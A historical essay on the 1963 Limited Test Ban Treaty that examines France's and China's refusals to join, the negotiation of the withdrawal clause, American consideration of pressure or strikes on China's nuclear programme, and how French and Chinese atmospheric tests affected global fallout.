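Unlike France, China tried to keep others out of the treaty. Its best prospect was Pakistan, which shared its hostility to India. According to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963), Chen told Pakistan's Ambassador Raza on 12 August that China could not sign because the treaty was "targeted against us". He hoped that Pakistan would stay out too, or at least sign with conditions. Raza replied that staying out would raise legal and technical difficulties. Pakistan would sign, but declare that the treaty would become worthless unless governments soon banned underground tests, stopped the spread of nuclear weapons and eventually destroyed them all. It had even agreed to sign in Moscow on behalf of the Philippines, which had no relations with the Soviet Union. Chen called this position "rather good" and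 did not press him further.

He also told Raza that the two countries should press for a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons, because he feared that the United States might give some to India. Five days earlier, Wang had told Cabot that the peoples of the world wanted to prevent nuclear war, not the spread of nuclear weapons. Beijing evidently wanted non-proliferation to apply to India but not to China.

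Zhou appealed to the interests of weak countries when he spoke to the Kenyans. He said that weak countries would bind their own hands and feet if they signed, and that the great powers would call them warmongers if they did not. Few governments accepted the argument. By early August, the CIA found only Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam repeating the Chinese line. Many of the governments that signed were in Asia and Africa, where China most wanted a following.

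China still refused to join the test ban after it had the bomb, though it changed its policy on later treaties. On the day of its first test, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It also proposed that all nuclear powers, and states about to become nuclear powers, agree not to use them, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. In 1966 the American ambassador asked whether China would consider a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, in connection with the LTBT. China turned this down because of the treaty, although the promise was close to its own proposal. People's Daily called the idea "a fraud" to lure China into the treaty, and China declared that it would not join under any circumstances, according to The Press' *Limited Test Ban* (1966).

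### The French and Chinese refusals compared

The Soviets often pointed out that China was on the same side as France. Pravda professed "astonishment" on 29 July that Chinese leaders should join the French in defending nuclear tests. The two governments did make similar arguments. Both said that the treaty disarmed nobody, that it suited countries that had finished most of their testing, and that the great powers had no right to settle such matters without consulting other countries. Both distrusted an ally's promises of protection and saw the bomb as a mark of rank. Each also proposed more radical disarmament that would have begun with sacrifices by others. France, whose own bombers were not yet in service, proposed starting with the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and China proposed starting with foreign bases. Neither would accept a ban on all tests, although both complained that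 the LTBT allowed underground ones.

France and China differed most in what they wanted from their allies. De Gaulle did not want the technical help that Washington was hinting at, whereas China had wanted Soviet help, which Moscow withdrew partly for the sake of a test ban. Zhou used the American approach to France as evidence against the treaty. He told the Kenyans that allies of the United States could still get what they needed to become nuclear powers, so in his account France benefited from the treaty.

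De Gaulle thought the treaty unimportant, but the Chinese saw it as a step towards war and urged other countries to reject it. China also had more to lose by signing. For France, the treaty mainly threatened the development of a hydrogen bomb, while China would have had to begin nuclear testing underground, without the Soviet specialists who had helped it until 1960.

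## The signatories' case for a treaty without France and China

Six months before the Moscow talks, American leaders doubted that a test ban without China was worth having. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said in December 1962 that a Chinese test would "destroy" a test ban. In January 1963 President Kennedy said that a treaty without China would not mean much. The United States still initialled one in July, knowing that China would refuse it and France very likely would too.

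Rusk had softened his position by 11 March, when he testified at a hearing printed as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963). Without naming either country, he told the senators that one existing nuclear power and another "apparently bent on developing nuclear weapons" might not join at first. He still wanted the ban because many other countries that could build a bomb might be persuaded to sign. The ban might also lead to an agreement that the nuclear powers would not hand over weapons and other countries would not make them.

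Rusk's military argument hardly depended on France or China, because it compared the United States with the Soviet Union. American weapons ranged from the equivalent of a few tens of tons of TNT to many megatons. The Soviets were ahead in very large yields, for which the American military had no use, and Rusk believed the American arsenal was more varied in the low and middle range. He doubted that either side could gain a lasting advantage from more tests, since the other would match or offset whatever it learned. If he was right, the United States should stop testing while it was confident of its position, whatever the much weaker French and Chinese programmes did.

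Rusk was still arguing for a ban on all tests, with inspectors on Soviet soil. The LTBT required no inspectors, and it made holdouts easier to tolerate. The three powers could go on developing warheads underground, whereas a total ban would have made them stop testing altogether while France and China carried on.

The case was weakest on the spread of nuclear weapons, which Rusk had called perhaps the most important danger of continued testing. The treaty did nothing to stop China, the country that worried Washington most and was about to become the fifth nuclear power. Kennedy conceded in his message to the Senate that the treaty could not wholly prevent the spread, but he called it "an important opening wedge" because many potential testers would sign and no party could help an outsider with a forbidden test (quoted in Bechhoefer, *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect*, 1973). On Kennedy's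 reasoning, the treaty might still hold back a sixth or seventh nuclear power.

### How the withdrawal clause took shape

The Americans also wanted a right to withdraw from the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, considered it essential to American security, and Harriman told Gromyko in Moscow that there could be no treaty without it.

The partial ban that the United States and Britain proposed in Geneva on 27 August 1962 already included a right to withdraw, through a procedure that involved a conference of all the signatories and could take up to 120 days. The grounds for withdrawal were considerably narrower than those in the final treaty, according to Bechhoefer, a lawyer who had worked on disarmament for the State Department.

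In Moscow, the Soviets at first wanted no withdrawal clause. Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that Gromyko thought dwelling on the possibility of leaving would spoil the treaty's effect on public opinion. Hailsham sympathized, saying that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. But the Soviets had already said that they would examine the situation if France kept testing. Hailsham argued that if governments had such exceptions in mind, they had better write them down, and that a clause would at least make them give notice.

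Harriman then said that Washington would feel differently about the clause if Moscow could assure it that China would join within a reasonable time, or would not become a danger that forced the United States to resume testing. Gromyko replied that he could give no assurances about China. Harriman therefore asked for wording broad enough to cover a first Chinese test without naming any country.

On 18 July Gromyko offered a clause that would let a party leave because of "extraordinary circumstances". He linked this concession to removing an article that allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, which the Americans reluctantly gave up. Washington found the withdrawal clause too broad. At the White House that day George Ball, the under secretary of state, doubted that the Senate would accept it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, he added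 that the Soviets had justified their return to testing in 1961 in much the same terms.

The next day Harriman proposed that a party could leave only if "any nuclear explosion has occurred in prohibited environments". He also wanted a time limit, so that no government could use an old explosion as an excuse to withdraw. Gromyko objected that this wording singled out a possible violator. Harriman answered that someone outside the three powers could set off the explosion, and that he did not expect any of the three to do so. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records that Hailsham then asked whether Gromyko would object to any mention of a nuclear event, even one that implied no violation. Gromyko replied "Yes, indeed!" and added that everyone would understand that the broader wording meant explosions.

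Gromyko also argued that the withdrawal clause was unnecessary because a sovereign state could leave a treaty whenever it liked. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Rusk gave Harriman the reply that a state always has the power to break a treaty, but has a right to withdraw only if the treaty grants one, another party violates it, or international law recognizes an exception. Bechhoefer thought the clause also made a practical difference. Without it, the Americans would have felt bound to go through lengthy procedures before they tested again, whereas the Soviets had ended the last pause by exploding a device and announcing it.

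The two sides settled the matter within three days. On 20 July Gromyko agreed that the circumstances must be "related to the contents of the treaty", according to the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. On 22 July Harriman asked only for a different English translation, with "extraordinary events" instead of "extraordinary circumstances" and "subject matter" instead of "contents". The department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22* reports that the Russian text stayed the same.

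The withdrawal clause in the final treaty makes leaving much easier than the 1962 draft did. It requires no conference, and each party judges for itself whether it has grounds to leave. A Chinese or French test would clearly relate to the treaty's subject matter, but so would many other events. Critics in the Senate complained that the clause reduced the parties' commitments almost to zero. The administration replied that the United States must stay ready to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union left.

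It is unclear whether the withdrawal clause was as necessary as Harriman claimed. The treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate and received 80, but some of those 80 senators might have voted against it without the clause. The clause did let Kennedy sign without first deciding what a Chinese bomb would mean.

### What each side meant to do about a test

The Soviets worried about France, an American ally, and the Americans worried about China, which was still formally a Soviet ally. Britain was less concerned about either, and Hailsham told the others that he did not see Britain withdrawing. The Soviet draft originally listed France among the first signatories. Khrushchev gave this up on 15 July, after Harriman accepted that it was important for France to join later.

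On 22 July Gromyko returned to the subject and reserved the right to issue a formal statement about France before the treaty took effect. In a private talk after the meeting, Harriman suggested adding a line to the treaty expressing the hope that all countries would join. Harriman reported in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* that Gromyko doubted this would be useful. Washington then told Harriman to warn the Soviets that if they made a statement about France, the United States would have to make a similar one about China. Each government could therefore embarrass the other over its ally, so both had reason not to make a statement.

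Kennedy settled the American position at a White House meeting on 23 July. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, he wanted Harriman to urge the Soviets not to comment on anything de Gaulle said about testing unless France tested. The United States would not withdraw merely because China announced that it would not sign, but it would reconsider if China appeared to be about to test a weapon. Kennedy had therefore dropped the idea that a treaty without China was worthless, but he had not decided to accept a Chinese test.

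The day before, Ball had predicted in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22* that the Soviet Union would not leave the treaty over a French test. He was arguing against offering de Gaulle nuclear help, and supporters of the offer warned that French testing would give Moscow an excuse to withdraw. So Ball had a motive to play down the danger, but he also had good reasons for his prediction.

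Harriman and his colleagues had the impression that the Soviets very much wanted the treaty. Ball thought that Khrushchev hoped to keep China and Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to turn opinion against China, especially in poorer countries where Moscow and Beijing were competing for control of the Communist parties. A French test would not defeat either purpose. If nearly every country had signed by then, the test would set off an outcry against France, and Ball expected the Soviets to lead it. If they left the treaty, they would lose the advantage of appearing to be on the side of peace.

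Ball also thought the withdrawal clause would make leaving awkward. The Soviet government would have to claim that a French test had jeopardized its supreme interests, but Khrushchev had made clear that a French bomb did not frighten him, though a German one might. Other governments would judge the claim, although no court or conference would rule on it.

The argument applied less well to the United States and China. According to one of his advisers, Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s" (Burr and Richelson, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, 2000). If he still believed this when China was ready to test, he could invoke his country's supreme interests more convincingly than Khrushchev could over France.

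### The tests of 1964 and 1966

By late summer 1964 American intelligence had concluded that China was about to test a nuclear weapon. Kennedy had meant to reconsider the treaty at that point, but he was dead, and officials had begun to change their view of the Chinese bomb. Late in 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department official, had found that a Chinese bomb would not seriously threaten American interests or alter the balance of power in East Asia.

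Burr and Richelson show that American officials had given more thought to attacking China's nuclear plants than Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later admitted. They drew up contingency plans for air strikes and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan. Under President Lyndon Johnson, Bundy was still attracted to using force. But the Soviets would not take part, and Johnson, who was running for election, wanted no confrontation. China exploded its device on 16 October without interference. Johnson's government kept looking for ways to slow the Chinese programme through trade controls, but he had tacitly decided to accept the Chinese bomb, and the United States stayed in the treaty.

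France resumed atmospheric testing in Polynesia in July 1966, and the Soviet Union stayed in the treaty too, as Ball had predicted. No other party withdrew after either test.

The signatories put some pressure on France, relying on the treaty's ban on helping outsiders to test. Bechhoefer reports that the State Department refused France export licences for essential components of its testing programme, and that Britain took similar steps. Canada demanded assurances that France would not use Canadian uranium in weapons, which caused a bitter quarrel between the two governments. These measures demanded much less of the signatories than leaving the treaty would have, but they achieved less than intended. The French apparently bought the important components from Sweden, which had also signed the treaty.

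Chinese testing also made it harder to check whether the signatories were complying. On 27 October 1966 the Soviet Union carried out an underground test of about one megaton on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, and China exploded a device in the atmosphere within fifteen minutes of it. A trade magazine reported that American instruments had picked up considerable debris from the Soviet test in the Far East and Europe, but it is doubtful whether anyone could have told it apart from the Chinese debris.

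The signatories' tests were not always cleaner than those of the holdouts. After a Soviet underground test leaked in January 1965, the Japanese weather bureau reportedly detected more radioactivity from it than from China's first atmospheric test. The United States asked for an explanation but did not pursue the matter. Governments that tolerated each other's leaks could hardly claim that fallout from a Chinese test forced them to leave the treaty.

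### Why nobody left

The treaty could hold without France and China mainly because the American and Soviet lead was so large. Harriman had wanted the withdrawal clause so that the United States could test again to improve its weapons if China became a danger. But a country with tens of thousands of warheads did not need new ones to deter a country that had just exploded its first device, and the Soviet Union did not need new ones to deter France. France and China would have had to come much closer to American and Soviet strength before their tests gave either power a military reason to resume testing in the atmosphere.

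The signatories could also respond to French and Chinese tests without leaving the treaty. If American designers wanted a new warhead because of China, they could test it under the Nevada desert, and the explosion at Novaya Zemlya showed that even a megaton was possible underground. This took away much of the signatories' reason to denounce the treaty, so the gap that France and China had complained about helped it survive their tests. Some governments had expected the opposite. The UN General Assembly's *Urgent need for suspension of nuclear and thermo-nuclear tests* records the Iraqi delegate, Pachachi, warning in October 1963 that underground testing might upset the balance between the powers and lead them to denounce the treaty.

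Withdrawing would also have been a poor response to a country that refused to sign. If the United States had resumed atmospheric testing because of China, the Soviet Union would probably have followed, and the Americans would have faced new Soviet weapons as well as Chinese ones. Rusk had told the senators in March that the treaty would last only as long as both powers found it useful. The Chinese and French tests did not change what the United States and the Soviet Union each gained from the other's restraint.

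## Whether France and China could have been brought in during 1963

Kennedy tried to change both countries' positions before he settled for a treaty without them. In July 1963 he hinted to de Gaulle that American help could replace French tests. He also told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would stop the Chinese programme or let the United States do it. Both attempts had failed by the end of the month. France might more plausibly have been brought in than China, because the Americans could offer help that France could have used, whereas they mainly considered pressuring or forcing China.

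### The offer to de Gaulle

The Americans first sounded out Paris in mid-June. Their ambassador, Charles Bohlen, told Couve de Murville that Kennedy would want to take account of "the needs of France" if it joined a ban. According to the State Department, Couve found this interesting. Bohlen added, speaking only for himself, that if signing meant that France had to forgo technical advances, the United States would discuss how it might help. Harriman (1963) reported on 12 July, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, that Macmillan also thought France would need "some special arrangement" and had volunteered to arrange it himself.

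The Americans already knew much of what France was testing to find out. If they had shared design information or test results, France could have skipped at least some of its atmospheric tests. An early draft of Kennedy's letter to de Gaulle offered to explore other ways of getting "the necessary technical information" to the French programme. American law allowed sharing nuclear secrets with an ally that already had a nuclear capability, though so far only Britain had received any.

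The letter reached the Élysée on 25 July, the day the negotiators initialled the treaty. *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle* began with the Sino-Soviet split, which Kennedy said might lead to developments that de Gaulle had long foreseen. He argued that a common Western front could make a vital difference at such a moment, and asked de Gaulle to put off a final decision until the three Western nuclear powers had talked. In a single sentence, he offered that the United States "would be willing to explore alternatives" that might make French tests in the three environments unnecessary. He admitted that this raised political and technical problems, and he no longer mentioned technical information.

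Bohlen had complained of the wording's "fuzziness" and feared that the French would use it against the Americans if the help turned out to be limited. But according to the State Department's record, Kennedy agreed with his advisers at the White House on 23 July that the sentence should not be more precise. He also removed a line about the need to avoid dismaying the allies, because he thought any mention of them would be a "red rag" to de Gaulle.

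### Ball's case against helping France

Ball had tried to stop the offer the day before. He began with the arguments for it, which he conceded had weight. One was that de Gaulle would sign only if he got the technology he would otherwise get from testing. Another was that France had been working on a deterrent since 1955, and it was unfair to obstruct the French after helping the British. Khrushchev already treated France as a nuclear power and could hardly object. The United States had also offered de Gaulle the terms it gave Britain at Nassau in December 1962, when Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris missiles for a British force committed to NATO.

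Ball thought the most serious danger lay in West Germany. Under the treaty, the Germans would have to accept that they would never have nuclear weapons. If the Americans helped France at the same time, they would be supporting de Gaulle's claim to a higher rank in Europe while asking Germany to accept permanent discrimination. Ball believed the years between the world wars had shown that Germans became dangerous when they were isolated and aggrieved. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer was due to leave office in October, so German politics were about to become less certain. Ball also expected the help to grow into something like the American nuclear relationship with Britain, which the Germans would find harder to tolerate every year.

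Ball also expected trouble with Moscow. He thought the Soviets would probably tolerate a French test, but would accuse the Americans of bad faith if Washington gave France the information it would have gained from testing. China would then press the Soviet Union for the same help. Since one purpose of the treaty was to frustrate China's nuclear ambitions, Ball thought this would be "running the wrong way with the ball". The offer would do harm even if de Gaulle turned it down, because it would suggest that white Western nations shared the bomb only with each other.

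Finally, Ball saw no American interest in a French nuclear force. De Gaulle wanted to be able to use it when the United States chose not to use its own, rather than to add to American strength, so Ball thought it was mainly a means of frustrating American policy. Delay and rising costs might make de Gaulle more cooperative. If the Labour Party won the next British election, it might give up Britain's deterrent, but probably not while Washington was helping France.

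The argument about Germany is hard to answer, because any help large enough to satisfy de Gaulle would also have offended Bonn. The prediction of Soviet anger is less certain. According to the State Department, Gromyko told Harriman the same day that he hoped American and British efforts to persuade France would succeed, and he can hardly have expected France to agree without getting something in return. Moscow had withdrawn its nuclear specialists from China three years earlier and was unlikely to send them back because of a bargain with France. But Ball was right about the propaganda, as Zhou's remarks to the Kenyans in September showed.

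Ball's strongest argument was that the treaty did not depend on France, so the United States did not need to secure France's signature by helping a French nuclear force it did not want.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought the signature mattered more. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) contains his account of a meeting on 21 July. McCone told Rusk afterwards that relations with de Gaulle must not get any worse. He suggested going through Gaston Palewski, the French atomic energy minister, before de Gaulle's press conference on 29 July, since de Gaulle would probably take a position there that he could not abandon without great embarrassment. Rusk did not take this up. McCone noted that Ball had "a pretty stiff neck" about France, but also that nobody at the meeting seemed to think anything could be done with de Gaulle at that time.

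### The NATO condition and de Gaulle's reply

If Kennedy insisted on making de Gaulle an offer, Ball wanted him to say at once that France must commit its force to NATO at least as firmly as Britain had committed its Polaris missiles. De Gaulle had refused those terms in January and would probably refuse them again, but Ball preferred an immediate refusal. If the letter left the condition out, de Gaulle might conclude that the Americans were at last ready to help him build a purely French deterrent, and would be angrier when he found out that they were not. Ball thought Kennedy would do better still to tell de Gaulle what the three powers were about to do in Moscow and not mention technology. He expected that most governments would then hurry to sign, and that France's African partners and European neighbours would make it harder for de Gaulle to hold out.

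Kennedy sent the vague letter anyway. De Gaulle publicly rejected the treaty four days later, and Kennedy told reporters on 1 August that he had received no other response. He again hinted at nuclear help and said he recognized France as a nuclear power under the American law on sharing secrets. But The Press reported him as adding that the problem also involved the organization of Western defence. On 8 August, Ball (1963), in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, advised Kennedy that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions.

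De Gaulle turned down the treaty before anyone had told him exactly what he would get for signing it. His refusal does not prove that no offer could have changed his mind, and Couve's interest in June suggests that the French might at least have listened.

But the simulation programme that made it easier for France to give up testing in 1996 was its own. In 1963 a substitute for testing would have come from the Americans, who wanted some say over the force they were helping to build, while de Gaulle wanted a force that France alone controlled. More time or a clearer letter would not have removed this conflict. Hydrogen bomb data with no conditions attached was the offer most likely to tempt him, and even then he might have preferred not to depend on the Americans. Ball expected him to give way under pressure from other governments, but France never signed the LTBT.

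### Pressure on China

American officials first considered pressuring China. Kennedy had raised the Chinese programme with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test ban talks was to stop or delay a Chinese bomb. Harriman wrote to him the next day that the United States and the Soviet Union together could "compel China to stop nuclear development", by threatening to destroy its nuclear plants if necessary.

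In February Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to make China accept a test ban. They replied on 29 April with a long study, which Burr and Richelson describe. It included some inducements, such as more trade, food aid and membership of international organizations. Most of the measures they report were coercive:

- diplomatic and propaganda campaigns;
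- sabotage, infiltration or invasion by the Nationalist Chinese from Taiwan;
- a naval blockade;
- a South Korean invasion of North Korea, to put pressure on China's border;
- air attacks on the nuclear plants with conventional bombs;
- a tactical nuclear weapon used on a selected Chinese target.

General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memorandum as acting chairman, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force" to make China sign. Even if the Americans succeeded, they would have no guarantee that China would keep its word. If they attacked alone, China might retaliate, the fighting might spread, and the attack would be hard to justify to the rest of the world. Soviet cooperation, or at least approval, could prevent escalation and lead to a quick Chinese surrender, but the chiefs doubted that Moscow would cooperate. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese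 Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, add that the chiefs did not grasp how deep the Sino-Soviet split was, and so overestimated Moscow's influence in Beijing.

LeMay's doubt about Chinese compliance applied to any government coerced into signing, since it would have every reason to cheat or leave once the threat eased. The inducements were at least aimed at getting China to sign willingly, but they were small compared with what it wanted from the United States, including the return of Taiwan and an end to American bases nearby. Kennedy could not have conceded either for the sake of a test ban.

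### Harriman's approach to Khrushchev

Civilian officials in Washington kept looking for Soviet help. On 17 May McGeorge Bundy proposed "a private and serious exchange of views" on the Chinese programme to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin refused and complained instead about the multilateral force, a proposed NATO fleet of nuclear missiles that would give West Germany and other allies some say in their use. Arthur Barber, one of Nitze's assistants, then wrote a paper called "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" ("Chicom" was official shorthand for Chinese Communist). His plan began with political persuasion, led by Moscow, and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes. He believed the Soviets would never agree unless Washington dropped or substantially changed the multilateral force.

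William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, also told a White House meeting in June that the two powers could together handle the Chinese "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities", presumably meaning a bombing. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) found the remark in the diary of Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The State Department had cut it from the published record. A few weeks before Harriman left for Moscow, Kennedy suggested giving up the multilateral force as part of an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved in the force.

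On 15 July Kennedy sent Harriman instructions on China. Harriman was to stress that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all". He was to find out what Khrushchev thought about limiting or preventing it, and whether Khrushchev was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action". Kennedy did not specify in the message what kind of action he meant.

Khrushchev did not want to discuss China. When Harriman mentioned it at their meeting that day, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports that Harriman tried again towards the end. Khrushchev answered that exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons. He said that only the United States and the Soviet Union had so far been able to pay for large stocks of weapons, so a Chinese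 explosion would not change the balance of forces.

They met again on 26 July, after the negotiators had initialled the treaty. Khrushchev said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because the countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. He would not agree to isolate Beijing as long as France stayed out of the treaty.

Khrushchev was more worried about a Chinese bomb than he sounded. In a State Department intelligence report from September, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, Hughes (1963) concluded that the Soviet leaders were clearly against one. According to a State Department footnote, Gromyko's wife had told the American ambassador at a reception in Moscow on 22 July that the treaty was needed so that when "those Chinese" exploded their first bomb, there would be a basis for calling them to account. But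 Khrushchev could hardly plan action with the Americans against another Communist state days after talks with a Chinese delegation had broken down, and while some of his own colleagues disliked the quarrel with China.

The Soviets preferred to let other governments put pressure on China. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of Pravda, told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join the treaty, and that poorer countries, especially in Africa, would then press China to follow. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman doubted that world opinion would affect Beijing, and China's nuclear test the following year proved him right.

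### How serious the idea of force was

Historians have argued since the 1980s about what Kennedy meant by "action". In 1988 Gordon Chang published the first documentary evidence that Kennedy and his advisers had considered using force against the Chinese programme. That same year Bundy dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The historian Lawrence Freedman agrees more with Bundy, and thinks Kennedy had nothing specific in mind and was not really pressing for a strike, while Burr and Richelson side with Chang.

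The documents show planning against China's nuclear plants. On 31 July, a few days after Khrushchev's refusal, William Bundy, a senior Pentagon official and McGeorge Bundy's brother, asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the plants with conventional weapons. The Chiefs finished it in mid-December, three weeks after Kennedy's death. The plan needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, discussed a commando raid with the CIA and then with Kennedy. Chiang and McCone agreed to set up a joint group to study it. That autumn a Taiwanese pilot tried and failed to fly a spy plane with an infrared camera over the plant at Baotou, where the Americans thought there was a reactor, to see whether it was running.

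It is harder to show that Kennedy had decided to use force, or was close to it. When Chiang proposed the raid, Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. He wanted better intelligence first, to avoid another failure like the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961. Even Foster, who said in 1964 that Kennedy had been willing to take physical action against China, described him as thinking out loud about an "anonymous airplane" that might destroy the plants. Bundy was wrong to deny that there had been serious planning, but he may have been right that Kennedy did not intend to use force.

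The planners were also wrong about Baotou, which American analysts thought housed a reactor making plutonium for the first Chinese bomb. The plant actually made a uranium compound used in enrichment. The first bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, where the Americans thought the plant was too small to produce weapons-grade material. An attack on Baotou might have caused delays but would have missed the main source of the explosive. Even a successful strike would have postponed China's first test without bringing China into the treaty, and it would have given Beijing a stronger reason to want a bomb than any it already had.

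### The link between the two holdouts

The Soviets wanted France in the treaty largely because of China. If France and the other important countries all signed, China would be the only important country outside it. By 23 July Harriman thought it "crystal clear" that Moscow was trying to isolate the Chinese and therefore placed "maximum importance" on French adherence. He also noticed that the Soviets did not want to appear to be pressing China themselves.

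France was therefore both a real obstacle to Soviet policy on China and a convenient excuse. Khrushchev had told Harriman on 15 July that the treaty did not depend on France joining, and he had his own reasons for refusing to act against China with the Americans. A French signature would have helped him shame the Chinese, but it probably would not have persuaded him to accept an American attack on their nuclear plants.

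Neither leading power could commit its own partner to the treaty. Hailsham told Khrushchev that he could not guarantee that France would join, and Khrushchev replied that he was not asking for guarantees. He thought even the Americans and the British probably did not know what France would do. According to *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23*, Harriman could only assure Gromyko that the United States would do everything possible to get France to join. Khrushchev had just failed to settle his quarrel with the Chinese party.

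The agreement itself also made France and China harder to persuade, because closer relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave them more reason to distrust both powers. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, Bohlen warned that many people in France believed Washington was ready to reconcile with Moscow even at Europe's expense, and he gathered that the Germans feared the same. The National Security Archive (2003) finds that the treaty deepened the split between the Soviet Union and China.

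The concessions that might have won more cooperation would also have hurt other countries. To interest Khrushchev in restraining China, Kennedy would probably have had to give up the multilateral force, which was meant to satisfy West Germany's wish for a part in nuclear decisions. To interest de Gaulle, he would have had to help France build a national nuclear force, which West Germany could not have. If he had done both, the Germans would have lost their share in NATO's nuclear weapons while the French gained American help with their own.

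## Whether the treaty reduced fallout despite French and Chinese tests

One declared aim of the LTBT was to end radioactive contamination of the environment. UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) credits the first report of UNSCEAR, the UN radiation committee, with laying the scientific grounds for the negotiations. Contamination did not end under the treaty. French and Chinese atmospheric tests continued until 1980, and at the Nevada site alone, 32 underground tests leaked enough to contaminate land outside it. But the amount of strontium-90 reaching the ground each year fell by about 90% between 1963 and 1967.

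### What France and China added

France and China exploded about 31 megatons (Mt) in the atmosphere after the treaty took effect, compared with 409 Mt by all countries before then. The figures below come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*. No country tested in the atmosphere in 1963.

| | Tests, 1945–62 | Yield (Mt) | Tests, 1964–80 | Yield (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
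| United States | 197 | 153.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 247.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Britain | 21 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 4 | 0.07 | 41 | 10.1 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 22 | 20.7 |
| All | 441 | 409.2 | 63 | 30.8 |

The American row includes the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Counts of French tests differ because some lists include safety trials, in which engineers set off only the conventional explosive in a device. UNSCEAR counts 41 nuclear explosions in Polynesia and lists five safety trials separately, while the CEA includes those five in its total of 46. *Genetic factors for differentiated thyroid cancer in French Polynesia* gives 44. UNSCEAR also counts one Chinese test fewer than the usual 23. The total after the treaty is therefore 63 or 69, depending on which counts are used, but the total yield is almost the same.

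After 1963, France exploded 10.1 Mt in the atmosphere and China 20.7 Mt. Their combined 30.8 Mt is 7 per cent of the 440 Mt that all countries ever exploded there. In the last two years of testing before the treaty, the nuclear powers exploded 256.9 Mt (86.5 Mt in 1961 and 170.4 Mt in 1962), most of it Soviet. France and China exploded 12 per cent of that amount in seventeen years. In 1968, their busiest year by yield, they exploded 7.6 Mt, less than a twentieth of the 1962 figure.

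These percentages understate the French and Chinese share of the fallout, because most of the harmful debris comes from fission. The Soviet test of about 50 Mt in 1961 drew only 3 per cent of its energy from fission, while the French and Chinese explosions after 1963 drew about 59 per cent. Those explosions released 18.3 Mt of fission energy out of a world total of 189 Mt, or nearly 10 per cent. Their share of the debris that spread around the world, excluding what fell near the test sites, was about 11 per cent.

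Governments have mostly kept the fission figures secret, so these are less certain than the yields. UNSCEAR assumed standard proportions of fission for most of the large tests, though for China it could use measurements of debris in the stratosphere. Even so, the original parties had clearly produced about nine tenths of the world's fallout before they signed.

### How the world dose changed

UNSCEAR also estimated how much radiation the average person received from fallout each year. It gave the dose in sieverts, a unit that weights radiation by its likely harm to the body. A millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert, and a microsievert (μSv) is a millionth.

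| Year | World average (μSv) | Southern hemisphere (μSv) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 60 | 19 |
| 1960 | 19 | 5 |
| 1962 | 110 | 59 |
| 1963 | 113 | 17 |
| 1965 | 45 | 12 |
| 1966 | 33 | 14 |
| 1970 | 22 | 11 |
| 1980 | 11 | 3 |
| 1999 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

The average dose peaked at 113 μSv in 1963, about 5 per cent of what people receive from natural sources. It fell by 60 per cent in the next two years, but stayed at 21 or 22 μSv from 1968 to 1971. Strontium-90 fallout recorded by monitoring stations around the world also fell, from 108 petabecquerels in 1963 (a petabecquerel is a million billion radioactive decays per second) to 10 in 1967. It then rose to between 12 and 13 in 1970 and 1971.

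French and Chinese tests slowed the decline in fallout. From 1968, Chinese debris supplied most of the new strontium-90 in the northern hemisphere, and French debris supplied the largest part in the southern hemisphere until 1976. The average dose in the southern hemisphere had been falling, but it rose in 1966, when France began testing in the Pacific, and again in 1970, when France exploded eight devices there. These doses were still small compared with those of 1962. Between 40 and 50 degrees south, a band that includes New Zealand's South Island, UNSCEAR puts the dose from long-lived substances at 1.65 times the hemisphere's average.

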